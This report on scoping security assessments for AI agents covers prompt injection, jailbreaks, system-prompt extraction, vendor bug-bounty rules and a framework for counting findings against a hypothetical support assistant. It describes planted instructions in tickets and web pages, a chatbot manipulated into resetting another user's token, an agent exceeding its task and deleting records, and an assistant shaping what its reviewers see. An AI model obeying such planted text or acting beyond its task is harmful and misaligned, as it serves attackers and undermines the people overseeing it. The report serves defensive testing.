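# Defining the scope of security assessments for non-deterministic AI systems

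## How security assessments work and what an AI agent adds

A security assessment is an authorised examination of what an attacker could do to a computer system. The owner and the assessors agree which machines and programs the assessors may attack, how, and until when. The assessors then probe the system and report its weaknesses, with evidence and advice on how to fix them. These methods were developed for networks, servers and applications that follow rules written by programmers. Many organisations now also run systems in which a language model, a program that generates text, chooses the next action. Such a system may respond differently when the same attack is repeated, and an attacker can sometimes influence its actions by placing text where the model will read it.

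The standard reference for the conventional part of a security assessment is the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-115. The guide is intended for federal agencies, though anyone may use it. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) still builds on its procedure.

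### Scans, penetration tests and red-team exercises

A vulnerability scan is quick and largely automatic. The scanner contacts each machine, identifies its operating system and applications, and checks them against a database of known flaws. It then lists outdated software, missing patches and unsafe settings, usually with a risk rating and often with a suggested fix. Scarfone and colleagues warn that scanners report many flaws that do not exist, miss flaws that are not in their databases, and rate risk on scales that differ between products. For example, a scanner might rate a file-transfer server as a moderate risk because it sends passwords unencrypted. If the organisation uses that server only for anonymous public access, there are no passwords to steal and the real risk is considerably lower.

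In a penetration test, testers attack the system with the tools and techniques that real intruders use. The guide divides the work into planning, discovery, attack and reporting, with a loop between discovery and attack. A tester who breaks into one machine returns to discovery from there, because that machine may give access to others that were out of reach before. Most penetration testers look for combinations of weaknesses that together give more access than any single one would. The owner receives a list of confirmed weaknesses and the access that each one gave. A good test also indicates how skilled an attacker would need to be and whether the defenders noticed anything. Penetration testing takes expert labour and can damage live systems, so the guide suggests that one test a year may be enough, with regular scans in between.

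A red-team exercise targets the whole organisation. NIST's glossary defines a *red team exercise* as a simulated attempt, under realistic conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. Testers may therefore target people as well as machines, for example by ringing the help desk and posing as an employee who has forgotten a password. The owner learns whether staff and systems together would stop a determined intruder, or at least notice one. The exercise covers fewer flaws, however, because testers who work without the IT staff's knowledge, as red teams often do, tend to enter through the most basic flaw they can find and leave many others undiscovered.

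"Red teaming" has a second meaning in the AI field. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, part of an open collection of guidance on AI security, uses "AI red teaming" for stress tests and simulated attacks on an AI system, and treats conventional penetration testing as a separate job. A company that orders "a red-team exercise" for its new assistant could therefore get either a test of the assistant with hostile prompts or a month-long attempt to break into the company.

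### Why a list of weaknesses is not a route

Suppose a scan of a small company's systems finds three weaknesses: an unpatched web server, rated medium; a settings file that any program on that server can read, rated low; and a database account with more rights than it needs, also rated low. A busy administrator might leave all of them until next quarter. A penetration tester breaks into the web server, finds the database password in the settings file, and uses it to log in and read every customer record. The scanner had listed every weakness the tester used, but it could not show how to combine them in sequence.

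Such a sequence, called a route, starts from a foothold, the limited access or influence an attacker has at first, and ends in privileged control, the power to read, change or command what only an administrator or another user should. Scarfone and colleagues observe that weaknesses rarely exist in isolation, and that a tool that rates each one low can leave the assessor "falsely confident". Allahbakhsh and colleagues require evidence before an exposed service or a scanner result counts as a compromise. Someone must show that an attacker with stated abilities can exploit it and that harm follows.

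Demonstrated routes cover only what the testers tried. Testers work to a deadline and avoid techniques that might bring the system down, while attackers have neither constraint. Scarfone and colleagues add that hands-on testing is less likely than a review of documents and settings to reveal faults in policy and configuration, and they advise organisations to combine the two. A test that reaches the customer database proves that a route exists, but when a test finds no route, the system may be sound or the testers may have run out of time.

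### Agreements, evidence and repair

Before any attack begins, the parties write down the scope of the assessment. The scope defines which components, attackers, actions and dates are covered and which are excluded. Under the NIST guide, the parties list the authorised systems by network address and keep a second list of systems that nobody may touch, such as a payroll database too important to risk. If part of the network belongs to another company, that company usually has to give written consent too. The plan also names the permitted techniques and unambiguously states any prohibitions, such as a ban on creating or modifying files.

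The rules of engagement govern conduct during the test. They authorise testers to do things that the organisation's policies normally forbid, such as breaking into machines. They set the testing hours and the addresses from which attacks will come, so that administrators can tell a test from a real intrusion. They also state when testing must stop, whom the testers must call, and who can allow work to resume. Testers need specific permission, normally in writing, to depart from the rules.

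A threat model states who the attacker is, what access they start with and what they want. The guide covers this by having planners identify "threats of interest" and choose a viewpoint for the test. External testers receive little more than a range of network addresses and must find out the rest from public sources. Internal testers receive an ordinary employee's access and knowledge, and try to gain greater access. Where an organisation wants both tests, the external one usually comes first, because testers who have seen the internal network can no longer imitate an outsider. The choice of viewpoint determines what a result means. Reaching the database is much more alarming if the testers began on the public internet than if they began with an administrator's password.

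Under the guide, testers keep a log as evidence, recording the date and time, the tester's name, the machine the tester used, the target, the tool and the exact command. The organisation can then distinguish the testers' actions from those of a real adversary who attacks in the same week. Testers must also rule out false alarms, preferably by hand, because a second automated tool may repeat the first one's mistake. Results that pass this check are reported as findings, a term whose meaning for AI systems is disputed.

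Repair, or remediation, starts from the cause of the weakness. One missing patch is a small job, but if a company applies patches late everywhere, its process is faulty and the same kind of hole will reappear. The guide recommends that the organisation try each fix on a copy of the system, get the change approved, install it, check that it works and keep track of what remains to be done. Scarfone and colleagues say that the test team can verify a fix only by performing a "mirror copy" of the original test. For a web server, this mostly means running the same commands again, but a language model may produce a different result from the same commands even if nobody has fixed anything.

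### The parts of an agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text, following patterns it learned in training from a very large body of writing. The text it receives for each response is its context. In an application, the context is one sequence that usually combines the developer's instructions, the user's message, documents retrieved by a search and the results of earlier actions.

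An agent is a language model connected to tools, which let it act as well as produce text. A tool is any function the model can call, such as searching a database, running a script or posting to a chat channel. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and permissions. When the model's output contains a request to search a database, the harness runs the search, adds the result to the model's context and calls the model again. This cycle repeats until the task is finished. Memory is text that the harness saves from one task and adds to the context of a later one.

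Many agents act through a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. The account has its own permissions, which may be far broader than those of the customer whose request the agent is handling.

Prompt injection is text from an attacker that a model treats as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the attacker sends the text to the model. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives in a document, a web page or a tool result, and the attacker may never interact with the model. The attack is possible because trusted instructions and untrusted material share the same context. Researchers have proposed ways to distinguish the two, but Allahbakhsh and colleagues judge that in current systems this separation is fragile and hard to verify once a task runs over several steps.

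*LLMs in Applications*, an article by the security consultancy Include Security, uses a constructed example to show that an attack may require little technique. A support chatbot can reset access tokens, which work like passwords for programs, but its instructions allow it to reset only the token of the customer who asks. When a user named Eve asks it to reset Bob's token, it refuses. She then writes that Bob has requested the reset, and the chatbot resets the token and gives her the new one. The fault lies in the design, which left the permission check to the model. No server malfunctioned, and a scanner would have found nothing that matched its database. Include Security would move the permission check to separate software that looks at the user's own credentials, which the model can neither see nor change. Eve's second message would then fail regardless of the model's output.

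The consultancy draws a rule of thumb from such cases, which is to assume that a user can reach anything the model can read or do. The rule works well for estimating how many hours an assessment needs, since a chatbot that only quotes public documents needs far less testing than one that can change accounts. Like a scanner's list, however, it only identifies what an attacker might reach, and a tester still has to show that the access is possible.

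OWASP AI Exchange lists other complications that agents bring: execution over many steps, the choice of tools during the task, messages between agents, and stored information that persists between sessions. Each lets an attacker's text spread further. Agents also have the older weaknesses of the accounts, databases, containers and network interfaces they depend on, and an intruder who takes over one of these by conventional means doesn't need prompt injection.

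### The example: a support assistant

From here on, this report uses an invented example, a company's assistant that handles customer support tickets. The assistant reads each new ticket, searches an internal knowledge base for similar problems and uses a service account to look up the customer's details in the customer-records system. If needed, it runs diagnostic scripts in a container, which isolates them from the rest of the machine. It then posts a summary to a staff chat, and engineers act on it.

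In normal use, a customer reports that an export keeps failing. The assistant finds a matching article, sees from the customer's record that the account is on an old plan, runs a script that reproduces the error, and writes in the chat that the account needs a settings change. An engineer then makes the change.

The attacker in this example can only file a ticket. They have no employee account, no stolen password, and no access to the chat or the knowledge base. Privileged control means administering the customer-records system, which includes reading and altering any customer's data and deciding who else may do so.

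Now the attacker reports a failing export too, and adds a paragraph addressed to the assistant. The paragraph might ask the assistant to include another customer's details in the diagnosis, supply a command for the container, or state that the known fix is to give the reporter's account administrator rights. If the assistant complies, it acts for someone who has no powers, using those the company gave it. Security specialists call this pattern the confused deputy. Even without powers of its own, the assistant could do harm if its summary recommends the wrong fix and an engineer trusts it.

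A conventional assessment would catch some of the problems here. A scan might find outdated software in the container, and a penetration tester would check whether an attacker could use the ticket form to send commands to the database behind it. But even if the form passes that test and safely stores whatever the customer types as text, the hostile paragraph is also text and still reaches the assistant intact.

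The company that commissions an assessment of this system must therefore decide whether to test only the model or also the harness, the service account, the container, the chat and the engineers who read it. It must also decide what to report, for example whether one misleading summary in twenty attempts is a security problem if no engineer acted on it. Finally, it needs to know how far an attacker who plants a ticket through a form that anyone can fill in could get towards administering every customer's records.

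## What non-determinism means for a security test

Suppose a tester files the same hostile ticket with the support assistant twenty times, and a misleading summary appears once. A colleague repeats the test a week later and gets none. The difference may be chance, or the knowledge base may have changed slightly, or somebody may have updated the assistant. There may also be a ticket that neither tester thought of and that succeeds every time. People use "non-determinism" for all of these, but they have different causes, and a tester has to handle each differently.

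### Variation between identical runs

A language model produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software then converts the scores into probabilities and often picks the next token by a random draw, called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours tokens with high scores. To calculate the probabilities, the software divides each score by the temperature, raises *e* to the power of each result, and divides each of those values by their sum.

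Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy example of a customer-support agent with four possible next steps. The scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, and only the temperature changes:

| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
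| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1.0 this agent denies the request about once in fifty runs, so a tester who tries it once will probably not see a denial. An unlikely token may change only the wording of a chatbot's reply, but in an agent it may change which tool the harness runs and everything the agent does afterwards.

The random draws come from an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. The sampled output repeats exactly if the model, context, settings, seed and arithmetic are all the same, though the arithmetic is the hardest to keep the same.

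### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

A model can give different outputs for the same prompt even at a temperature setting of zero, where the software normally takes the highest-scoring token every time instead of drawing one at random. Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab showed this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025. They sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large Qwen3 model at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 outputs placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

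The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. If a computer adds 10²⁰ to 0.1 and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 disappears in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it groups its additions. The scores for one request therefore shift slightly with the number of other requests on the server. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, the shift can reverse their order, and the rest of the text may then differ.

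A server that receives exactly the same set of requests produces exactly the same outputs, but an individual user can't control what everyone else sends. For ordinary text generation, Thinking Machines Lab rejects the popular explanation that outputs vary because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.

When the team switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. These routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after one improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described a similar mode for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. That mode was about 34% slower on average. It accepts a seed for each request, so even sampled output repeats. LMSYS recommended it mainly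 for debugging and reproducibility. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes from this work that exact repeatability is a "tractable engineering problem" rather than a fundamental limit.

A company can use such a mode if it runs its own model, but if it rents one, it usually can't control how the provider's servers run it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports sparse differences across thousands of queries to OpenAI's service, even with fixed seeds.

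The Feynman experiment counted different texts, though, and all eighty biographies might have been acceptable. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured whether models refuse harmful requests, which is closer to a security result. He put 876 requests to four fairly small models, running each request twenty times per model (four temperatures with five seeds each), and had another language model label each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once across the twenty runs for 18 to 28% of the requests. Even at temperature zero it changed for about 5 to 12%, although Larsen attributes part of this to inconsistent labelling. These rates may not apply to larger models or to prompt injection against an agent, but they suggest that one refusal is weak evidence that the next attempt will also fail.

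The method of judging answers can affect the result as much as the model does. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of attempts to get past a model's refusals, repeating unchanged requests had an apparent success rate of 100% when answers were checked only for refusal phrases, but 50% when a language model assessed them. Testers should therefore keep the full output of every trial as well as the verdict, so that someone else can judge it again.

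A tester can often fix the temperature and seed, and should always record them. Fixed runs are good for diagnosis because if the tester changes one instruction and the result changes, the instruction is the likely cause. But a hundred repeats of one perfectly fixed run amount to a single observation. And if the live assistant samples at temperature 0.7, a test at temperature zero examines behaviour that an attacker may never encounter. To learn how often an attack works in practice, the tester has to run it repeatedly at the live settings.

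### Sensitivity to wording, documents and history

An assistant that always gave the same output for the same input could still respond differently to two tickets that differ by one sentence. Allahbakhsh and colleagues note that retrieved documents and conversation history can also change a model's output, and that an agent may choose different tools depending on what it observed in earlier steps. If an employee edits a knowledge-base article between two trials, the trials may not be the same test even if the tester files the same ticket.

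The remedy is to keep the whole context the same across trials, not just the ticket. The tester can restore the knowledge base and the assistant's memory to a saved state before each trial, and set the harness to log the exact text sent to the model. Hydari and Iqbal also suggest replaying recorded tool results. This makes runs easier to compare, but a test that replays a reply from the customer-records system can't show whether the real system would have refused the request.

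Testers can only sample the possible wordings, and an average over their sample can mislead. Suppose one wording in fifty extracts another customer's record every time, and the rest never do. The average success rate is 2%, but an attacker who finds that wording succeeds on every attempt. If instead every wording works 2% of the time, the average is the same, but the attacker needs about fifty tickets per success, and the staff may well notice. A report should therefore give results for each wording separately.

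### Change over time

A provider can replace the model or change its servers. The company can rewrite the assistant's instructions, add a tool or widen the service account's permissions. Moving the same model to a different host may also matter, since *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* notes that identical open-weight models have performed differently across providers.

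The company can agree to freeze its own instructions, tools and permissions during the assessment, and can ask for a fixed model version if the provider offers one. The testers record all of these, with dates. Running a few identical trials at the start and end may reveal a large unannounced change. Testers can't test future versions, however, so the system needs new tests after major updates.

### Attacks that nobody has tried

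*Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, published by the security company NVISO in March 2026, describes a chatbot with one rule, never to reveal its internal instructions. The team behind it had tested it against known attacks and was satisfied with the coverage. Two days after launch, a user got the instructions out with a variation on a familiar trick, which is to confuse the model about its role. The team's automated tests had never included that variation.

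Running the old tests a thousand more times might not have helped, because repetition narrows the uncertainty about attacks the testers already have, and this one was missing from their list. Conventional penetration tests have the same limit. Testers cannot honestly report a percentage of "attacks covered", because nobody can draw a random sample from attacks that no one has invented. They can record what they tried and for how long. They can also widen the search with new people and methods, or with a public catalogue such as MITRE ATLAS, which organises known techniques against AI systems.

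### The argument that AI systems are untestable

Some people conclude from all this that security testing of AI systems is impossible. NVISO describes this as a common objection. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. A test needs an expected output to compare with the actual one.
2. A language model has no single expected output.
3. Therefore nobody can test a system built on one.

The second premise is largely true. NVISO contrasts a function that must return 10 when given 100 with a request to summarise meeting notes, for which three bullet points and two paragraphs may both be correct. Making the model repeat the same summary every time would not help, because the tester would still have to decide whether that summary was acceptable.

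A security test needs some way to distinguish acceptable results from unacceptable ones, and it can do this without predicting the exact output by checking a limit, such as "no other customer's record leaves the system". To check that limit in an assistant that handles support tickets, a tester could create a fictitious customer with a unique phone number, file hostile tickets from another account, and watch every channel through which data could leave. If the number turns up, the assistant has broken the limit, whatever else it wrote. Because the assistant might disguise the number, the tester would also check the logs of the customer-records system to see whether the assistant opened the fictitious record. Conventional penetration testers already work in much the same way: they can tell whether they have reached the customer database without predicting every byte a server will send back.

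One leaked record proves that the limit can fail. A clean run proves much less, because the next run may differ, but many clean runs make a high success rate for that attack unlikely under the tested conditions. More clean runs support a lower rate. Allahbakhsh and colleagues accept that such evidence may be probabilistic, and ask for reports to include the success rate or the conditions for reproducing the result.

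NVISO advises testers to "bound behavior and validate the bounds" rather than cover every path, with ordinary software around the model to enforce those bounds. The advice is sound, but part of its reasoning goes too far: NVISO calls non-determinism intentional and a core strength of AI, and argues that a fully deterministic system would start to look like traditional automation. In the Feynman experiment, the variation was a side effect of how servers group their arithmetic. Removing it did not change the model, which could still respond to questions for which no programmer had written a rule.

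The method also depends on which limits people choose and whether they can check them. One of the most important limits for the support assistant is "The summary must not mislead the engineer." To test it, a person or another model has to judge each summary, and judges can disagree. If a limit holds throughout a test, that shows only that it held against the attacks tried, on the version tested. NVISO acknowledges that nobody can list all hostile inputs, and that a model with a fixed seed and zero temperature can still break policy. Its article relies on reasoning and a single incident, and gives no measurement of how many problems such tests catch.

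### What stays deterministic in the support assistant

Much of the support assistant is ordinary software that follows fixed rules. NVISO names input validation, output filtering, authentication and rate limiting as parts that testers can still examine by traditional means. An output filter belongs on that list only if it uses fixed rules, because a filter built on another language model may vary as well. For the support assistant, the main checks of this kind are:

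| Part | Rule | Direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Only logged-in staff can open the chat | Try to open it with no login, then with an expired one |
| Permissions | The service account cannot grant administrator rights | Log in as the service account and try to grant them |
| Network rules | The container can contact only approved addresses | Try to connect from the container to other addresses |

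None of these tests involves the model, so the tester does not need to repeat them dozens of times to estimate a rate. A rule that behaves the same way every time can still be a bad rule. For example, if the service account has permission to read every customer's record, the customer-records system will always allow it to do so.

It therefore makes sense to test permissions before prompts. If the customer-records system blocks the service account from granting administrator rights, no wording in a ticket can make the assistant grant them through that account, and the tester can spend the time elsewhere. If the account can read every record, keeping other customers' data safe may depend on how the model responds to a hostile ticket, and the tester will need repeated trials to find out how often the model fails.

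## What counts as a finding

Before testers can count how often the support assistant fails, they and the company must agree on what a failure is. Suppose one hostile ticket gets the assistant to reveal its own instructions and another makes a summary misleading. A review of the settings then shows that the service account can delete customers, which the assistant never needs to do. The testers could report all of this as security problems, or none of it, depending on which of four definitions they use:

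- The resource definition: an attacker compromised a resource, such as a server, an account or a database.
- The output definition: an attacker changed what the model wrote or which steps it took.
- The victim definition: the system exposed or altered another person's data, or used that person's authority.
- The objective definition: an attacker with stated, realistic access induced behaviour that violates an operational objective, meaning an outcome or limit that the system should uphold even under attack.

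### Compromised resources and changed outputs

Conventional penetration testers mostly use the resource definition. Their evidence is a change that anyone can verify, such as a command line on someone else's machine, a copy of a restricted file or an account with new permissions. Owners rarely dispute such evidence. But a ticket that causes the assistant to recommend the wrong fix changes no server, account or database, so this definition does not count it as a finding.

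The output definition, which the benchmark study *Breaking Agent Backbones* uses, covers that ticket. It also suits automated testing, because a program can compare the model's output with and without the attacker's text. It works well for comparing models, but it is too broad for judging a whole system. Customers' tickets are supposed to influence the summary, and even a request for a reply in French changes the output. To exclude such cases, testers have to specify which changes are unacceptable, which amounts to writing objectives. The definition also ignores what happens after the model responds, so a request for a forbidden action counts as a finding even if the harness blocks it and the attacker gains nothing.

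### Harm to another person

Large AI vendors receive reports from many outside researchers and need a rule that their staff can apply quickly. Most vendors check whether the reported problem has a victim other than the person who reported it.

Microsoft first published its AI rules in August 2023 as an addition to its existing severity ratings, which it noted already covered many flaws in AI systems (Microsoft, 2023). In the current version, Microsoft rates a prompt injection by its consequence. One that lets an attacker extract another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf is Critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and Important if the victim must click at least once. Microsoft does not count extracting a service's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, as a vulnerability.

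Microsoft rates attacks that infer hidden information from a model's answers by how confidential the information is. Stealing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, is Critical if they are confidential and Low if they are public. Microsoft counts an inference attack only if the attacker can be sufficiently confident of the result. This condition makes sense because language models invent plausible details, and an attacker can do little with a customer record that might be fictitious. For harmful content, such as hate speech or weapons advice, Microsoft decides whether to investigate but assigns no severity.

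Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish security vulnerabilities from abuse risks. A security vulnerability is a loophole that needs a fix, while an abuse risk is often inherent in a useful feature and calls for protection against exploitation at scale. Google handled many AI reports under its abuse programme until October 2025, when it launched its AI Vulnerability Reward Program, which put both kinds of AI report under a single set of rules. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, an issue counts as AI-related if interaction with a generative model is an integral part of it.

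Google's AI bug bounty programme pays up to $20,000, before bonuses, for attacks that modify a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Gmail. It also covers leaks of sensitive data, theft of model parameters and lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections among the exclusions, but *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, a conference abstract by Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo, describes a focus that includes data theft and "rogue actions" caused by indirect prompt injection. The two accounts are consistent if Google pays for the harm to the victim and not for the injection alone.

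OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026 for issues that pose real risks even if they do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. One category covers attacker text that hijacks a victim's agent, if the hijack works at least half the time. Another covers any other potentially harmful action by an OpenAI agent if the report indicates "plausible and material harm". The second category's description does not mention an attacker, so it may include harm that an agent causes on its own. If a flaw lets users exceed their permissions, OpenAI directs the report to its separate security programme.

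### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards normally prevent. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, a 2024 review of the company's first year of paying for AI reports, gives three reasons for excluding them:

1. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its impact on other users is hard to assess.
2. Google pays the first person to report a bug, and it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same bug.
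3. A model may have an infinite number of possible jailbreaks, and complete protection may be infeasible.

Google added a practical reason when it launched the 2025 programme. Safety teams need to know the model version and the user's context, which the feedback function inside each product records automatically (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we’re securing the AI frontier*).

The difficulty with duplicates matters for a public reward scheme, but much less for a commissioned assessment, where testers are paid for their time. The endless supply of jailbreaks doesn't settle the question either, because there may be just as many ways to word a prompt injection, and Google still pays for those that harm a victim. The main objection is to the remaining point, that a jailbreak affects no other user. Someone who gets dangerous instructions from a chatbot in their own session may use them against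 people who have never opened it. Google acknowledges that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects" and says researchers have consistently asked it to do more to include them.

The reward programme excludes jailbreaks, but anyone can still report one through the feedback button. A researcher who can earn $20,000 for an account takeover and nothing for a jailbreak has a reason to look for account takeovers instead, so some harmful jailbreaks probably go unreported. Google's review gives no figures on how many. Vendors have partly filled this gap. OpenAI runs occasional private programmes for particular harms, such as biological risk, and in 2024 Google planned grants for research on jailbreaks. A company that commissions an assessment can do the same by naming the content that would do serious harm if its assistant produced it.

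### Violated objectives

Allahbakhsh and colleagues build the objective definition from several other terms. An *AI-enabled system* is one in which learned models materially influence behaviour that affects operational outcomes. *AI-governed behaviour* is whatever such models materially shape, including text, tool calls, rankings and summaries. An *adversarial influence path* is a sequence of attacker actions that is feasible under the stated threat model. For example, changing a model's weights may be feasible for an intruder who has broken into the company's weight storage, but not for someone who can only file a ticket.

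Penetration means feasibly inducing, under an explicit threat model, AI-governed behaviour that violates one or more operational objectives. A tester succeeds by demonstrating this. Behaviour violates an objective when it "causes, enables, or materially contributes to" the objective's failure, so a system can violate an objective by misleading a person as well as by acting directly.

The paper's worked example is an assistant in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. The assistant summarises alerts and suggests how serious each one is and what to do next. A person must approve destructive actions, but the assistant influences which incidents the analysts look at. The test has six steps.

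1. The testers write down objectives specific enough to test. "The assistant should be trustworthy" is too vague. The example's objective is that nobody may downgrade, close or fail to escalate a high-severity incident without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation.
2. They identify the behaviour that could affect the objective. Here it includes the summary, the severity recommendation and any change to the ticket.
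3. They work out where the attacker can exert influence. The attacker in the example has no login and cannot see the assistant's instructions, but does control some of the material it reads, such as web pages, file names, email headers and entries in logs.
4. They define failure before the test begins. The assistant fails if, for example, it rates a serious incident below the escalation threshold, leaves signs of an intrusion out of the summary or recommends closure despite evidence of an attack. A clumsy sentence is not a failure, and neither is a rating that an analyst would merely have set differently.
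5. They run the scenario. A first run without hostile text confirms that the assistant rates the incident correctly. The testers then plant the text, for instance on a web page that resembles a software-update notice and tells automated systems to treat related alerts as false positives. They repeat the run and record the settings, the retrieved material, the tool calls and the final state of the ticket.
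6. They report the whole chain from the attacker's action to the violated objective. "The model was fooled" does not qualify as a finding.

The paper distinguishes five possible results. *Confirmed penetration* means the testers have demonstrated the complete chain. *Conditional penetration* occurs only under particular settings or permissions. *Behavioural susceptibility* means the attacker influenced the system without violating an objective. A *non-security model failure* is an error with no feasible attack behind it. *No penetration* means the testers observed none under the threat model they used. The middle categories let testers report an odd result without exaggerating or discarding it.

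A fix may require changes at several points in the chain. In the example, the company could label outside material as untrusted, require an analyst to confirm every downgrade, and check summaries against the original alert data. If it only filtered out the phrase the testers used, the assistant might still follow a differently worded instruction.

The paper's example is hypothetical and it reports no trials, so it explains how to organise evidence but does not show that two teams would reach the same verdict. The paper also describes conventional penetration as a special case of the new definition, which is not quite right. The formal definition requires AI-governed behaviour, but an intruder can copy the customer database through an unpatched server without involving a learned model. Testers should therefore keep the resource definition alongside the new one.

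A larger problem is that the result depends on which objectives somebody wrote down. If a company forgets to list the confidentiality of customer records, a leak of those records might not, on a literal reading, count as a finding. Allahbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that objectives are difficult to specify and depend partly on judgements about what is acceptable.

### Seven hard cases

The table applies all four definitions to cases that testers are likely to argue about.

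| Case | Resource compromised | Output changed | Victim affected | Objective violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker extracts the system prompt | Only if it contains a working password or similar secret | Yes | Only if it exposes someone's data or access | Only if secrecy is an objective |
| An attacker jailbreaks the model in their own session | No | Yes | No | Only if an objective forbids the content |
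| The model gives a wrong answer with no attacker involved | No | No | No | No |
| Planted text skews a summary that staff rely on | No | Yes | Disputed | Yes, if an objective covers the summary |
| A hostile ticket leaks another customer's record to the attacker once in 200 runs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if confidentiality is an objective |
| An agent exceeds its task without any prompting by an attacker | No | No | Yes, if it touches someone else's data or authority | No |
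| A service account has excessive powers that nobody has exploited | No | No | No | No |

Vendors disagree on whether extracting a system prompt counts as a finding. Microsoft excludes it entirely. Google's 2023 criteria, which Dark Reading's *Establishing reward criteria for reporting bugs in AI products* reproduces, accepted it only when the prompt contained sensitive information. Google's 2023 rule seems more useful for most assistants because it focuses on whether a secret was exposed, though developers should not put a password in the prompt at all. But for a chatbot like the one in NVISO's example, whose only rule was never to reveal its instructions, extraction itself violates the objective.

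The skewed summary is harder to classify because nobody's data has moved and the engineer may notice the error. But Google's 2023 criteria included prompt injections into tools whose responses are used for decisions that directly affect victims. Allahbakhsh and colleagues also warn against assuming that human review solves the problem, since an assistant that chooses what its reviewer sees can undermine the review.

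The wording of the objective determines whether a misleading summary counts as a finding when no engineer acted on it. If the objective is "No outsider gains administrator rights", the summary shows only that the assistant can be manipulated. If it is "The summary must not recommend new rights merely because a ticket asks for them", the summary itself is the violation. The second version is better for testing because testers can check it without waiting for an employee to make a mistake.

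The leaked record is a finding under all four definitions, as long as confidentiality is among the objectives. The attacker read someone else's record, even if the attack succeeded only once in 200 attempts. The low success rate affects how urgent the problem is and makes it harder to reproduce and confirm. Google's review describes staff who cannot tell whether they are repeating an attack wrongly, the report is mistaken, or the failure "just happens about once every hundred times". The testers' logs from the successful run are therefore essential.

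When an agent exceeds its task unprompted, no attacker is involved, so Allahbakhsh and colleagues would class the event as a non-security model failure. That label could mislead a company whose agent has deleted customer records. The damage is the same as if an attacker had caused it, and the same limit on permissions might have prevented it. The company should treat the event as an incident even if the testers do not call it a penetration.

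None of the four definitions covers the over-broad service account, because they describe attacks or harm that have already happened, and neither has happened here. A conventional review would still report the account's excessive permissions as a weakness, so the company could remove them without waiting for someone to find a hostile prompt that uses them.

For the support assistant, a sensible rule is to report a result as a finding if a resource was compromised or an attacker caused the assistant to violate a written objective. The objectives should always forbid giving an attacker another person's data or letting the attacker act with another person's authority. The report can separately list unexploited weaknesses and harmful failures that involved no attacker, so that they still get fixed. If an attack changes the output without violating an objective, the testers should record it as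 a lead for further testing.

### Severity and success rate

Owners also need to know which findings to fix first. The usual tool is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which converts a description of a flaw into a number from 0 to 10. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) gives this description in full for a flaw in Microsoft's workplace assistant. An attacker could exploit the flaw over a network, with low complexity and no privileges, but needed some action by a user. The impact was high on confidentiality, low on integrity (the accuracy of data) and nil on availability.

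In CVSS version 3.1, each of these words stands for a fixed number. For a flaw like this one, the calculation is:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × network access × complexity × privileges × user interaction = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84
- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality)(1 − integrity)(1 − availability)] = 6.42 × [1 − 0.44 × 0.78 × 1] = 4.22

The sum is about 7.05, and the system rounds it up to 7.1, which falls in the High band.

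The formula has no input for a success rate. The closest is complexity, which has only two settings. "Low" means the attacker can expect repeatable success, and "high" means success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. An injection that works in one trial out of five does not clearly fit either. If an assessor changed the Copilot flaw's complexity to high, its score would fall to 5.9, a Medium rating. But an attack that works one time in three and one that works one time in 300 could both receive that setting and the same score. The newer version 4.0 moves some of the conditions that affect success to another input, which also has only two settings.

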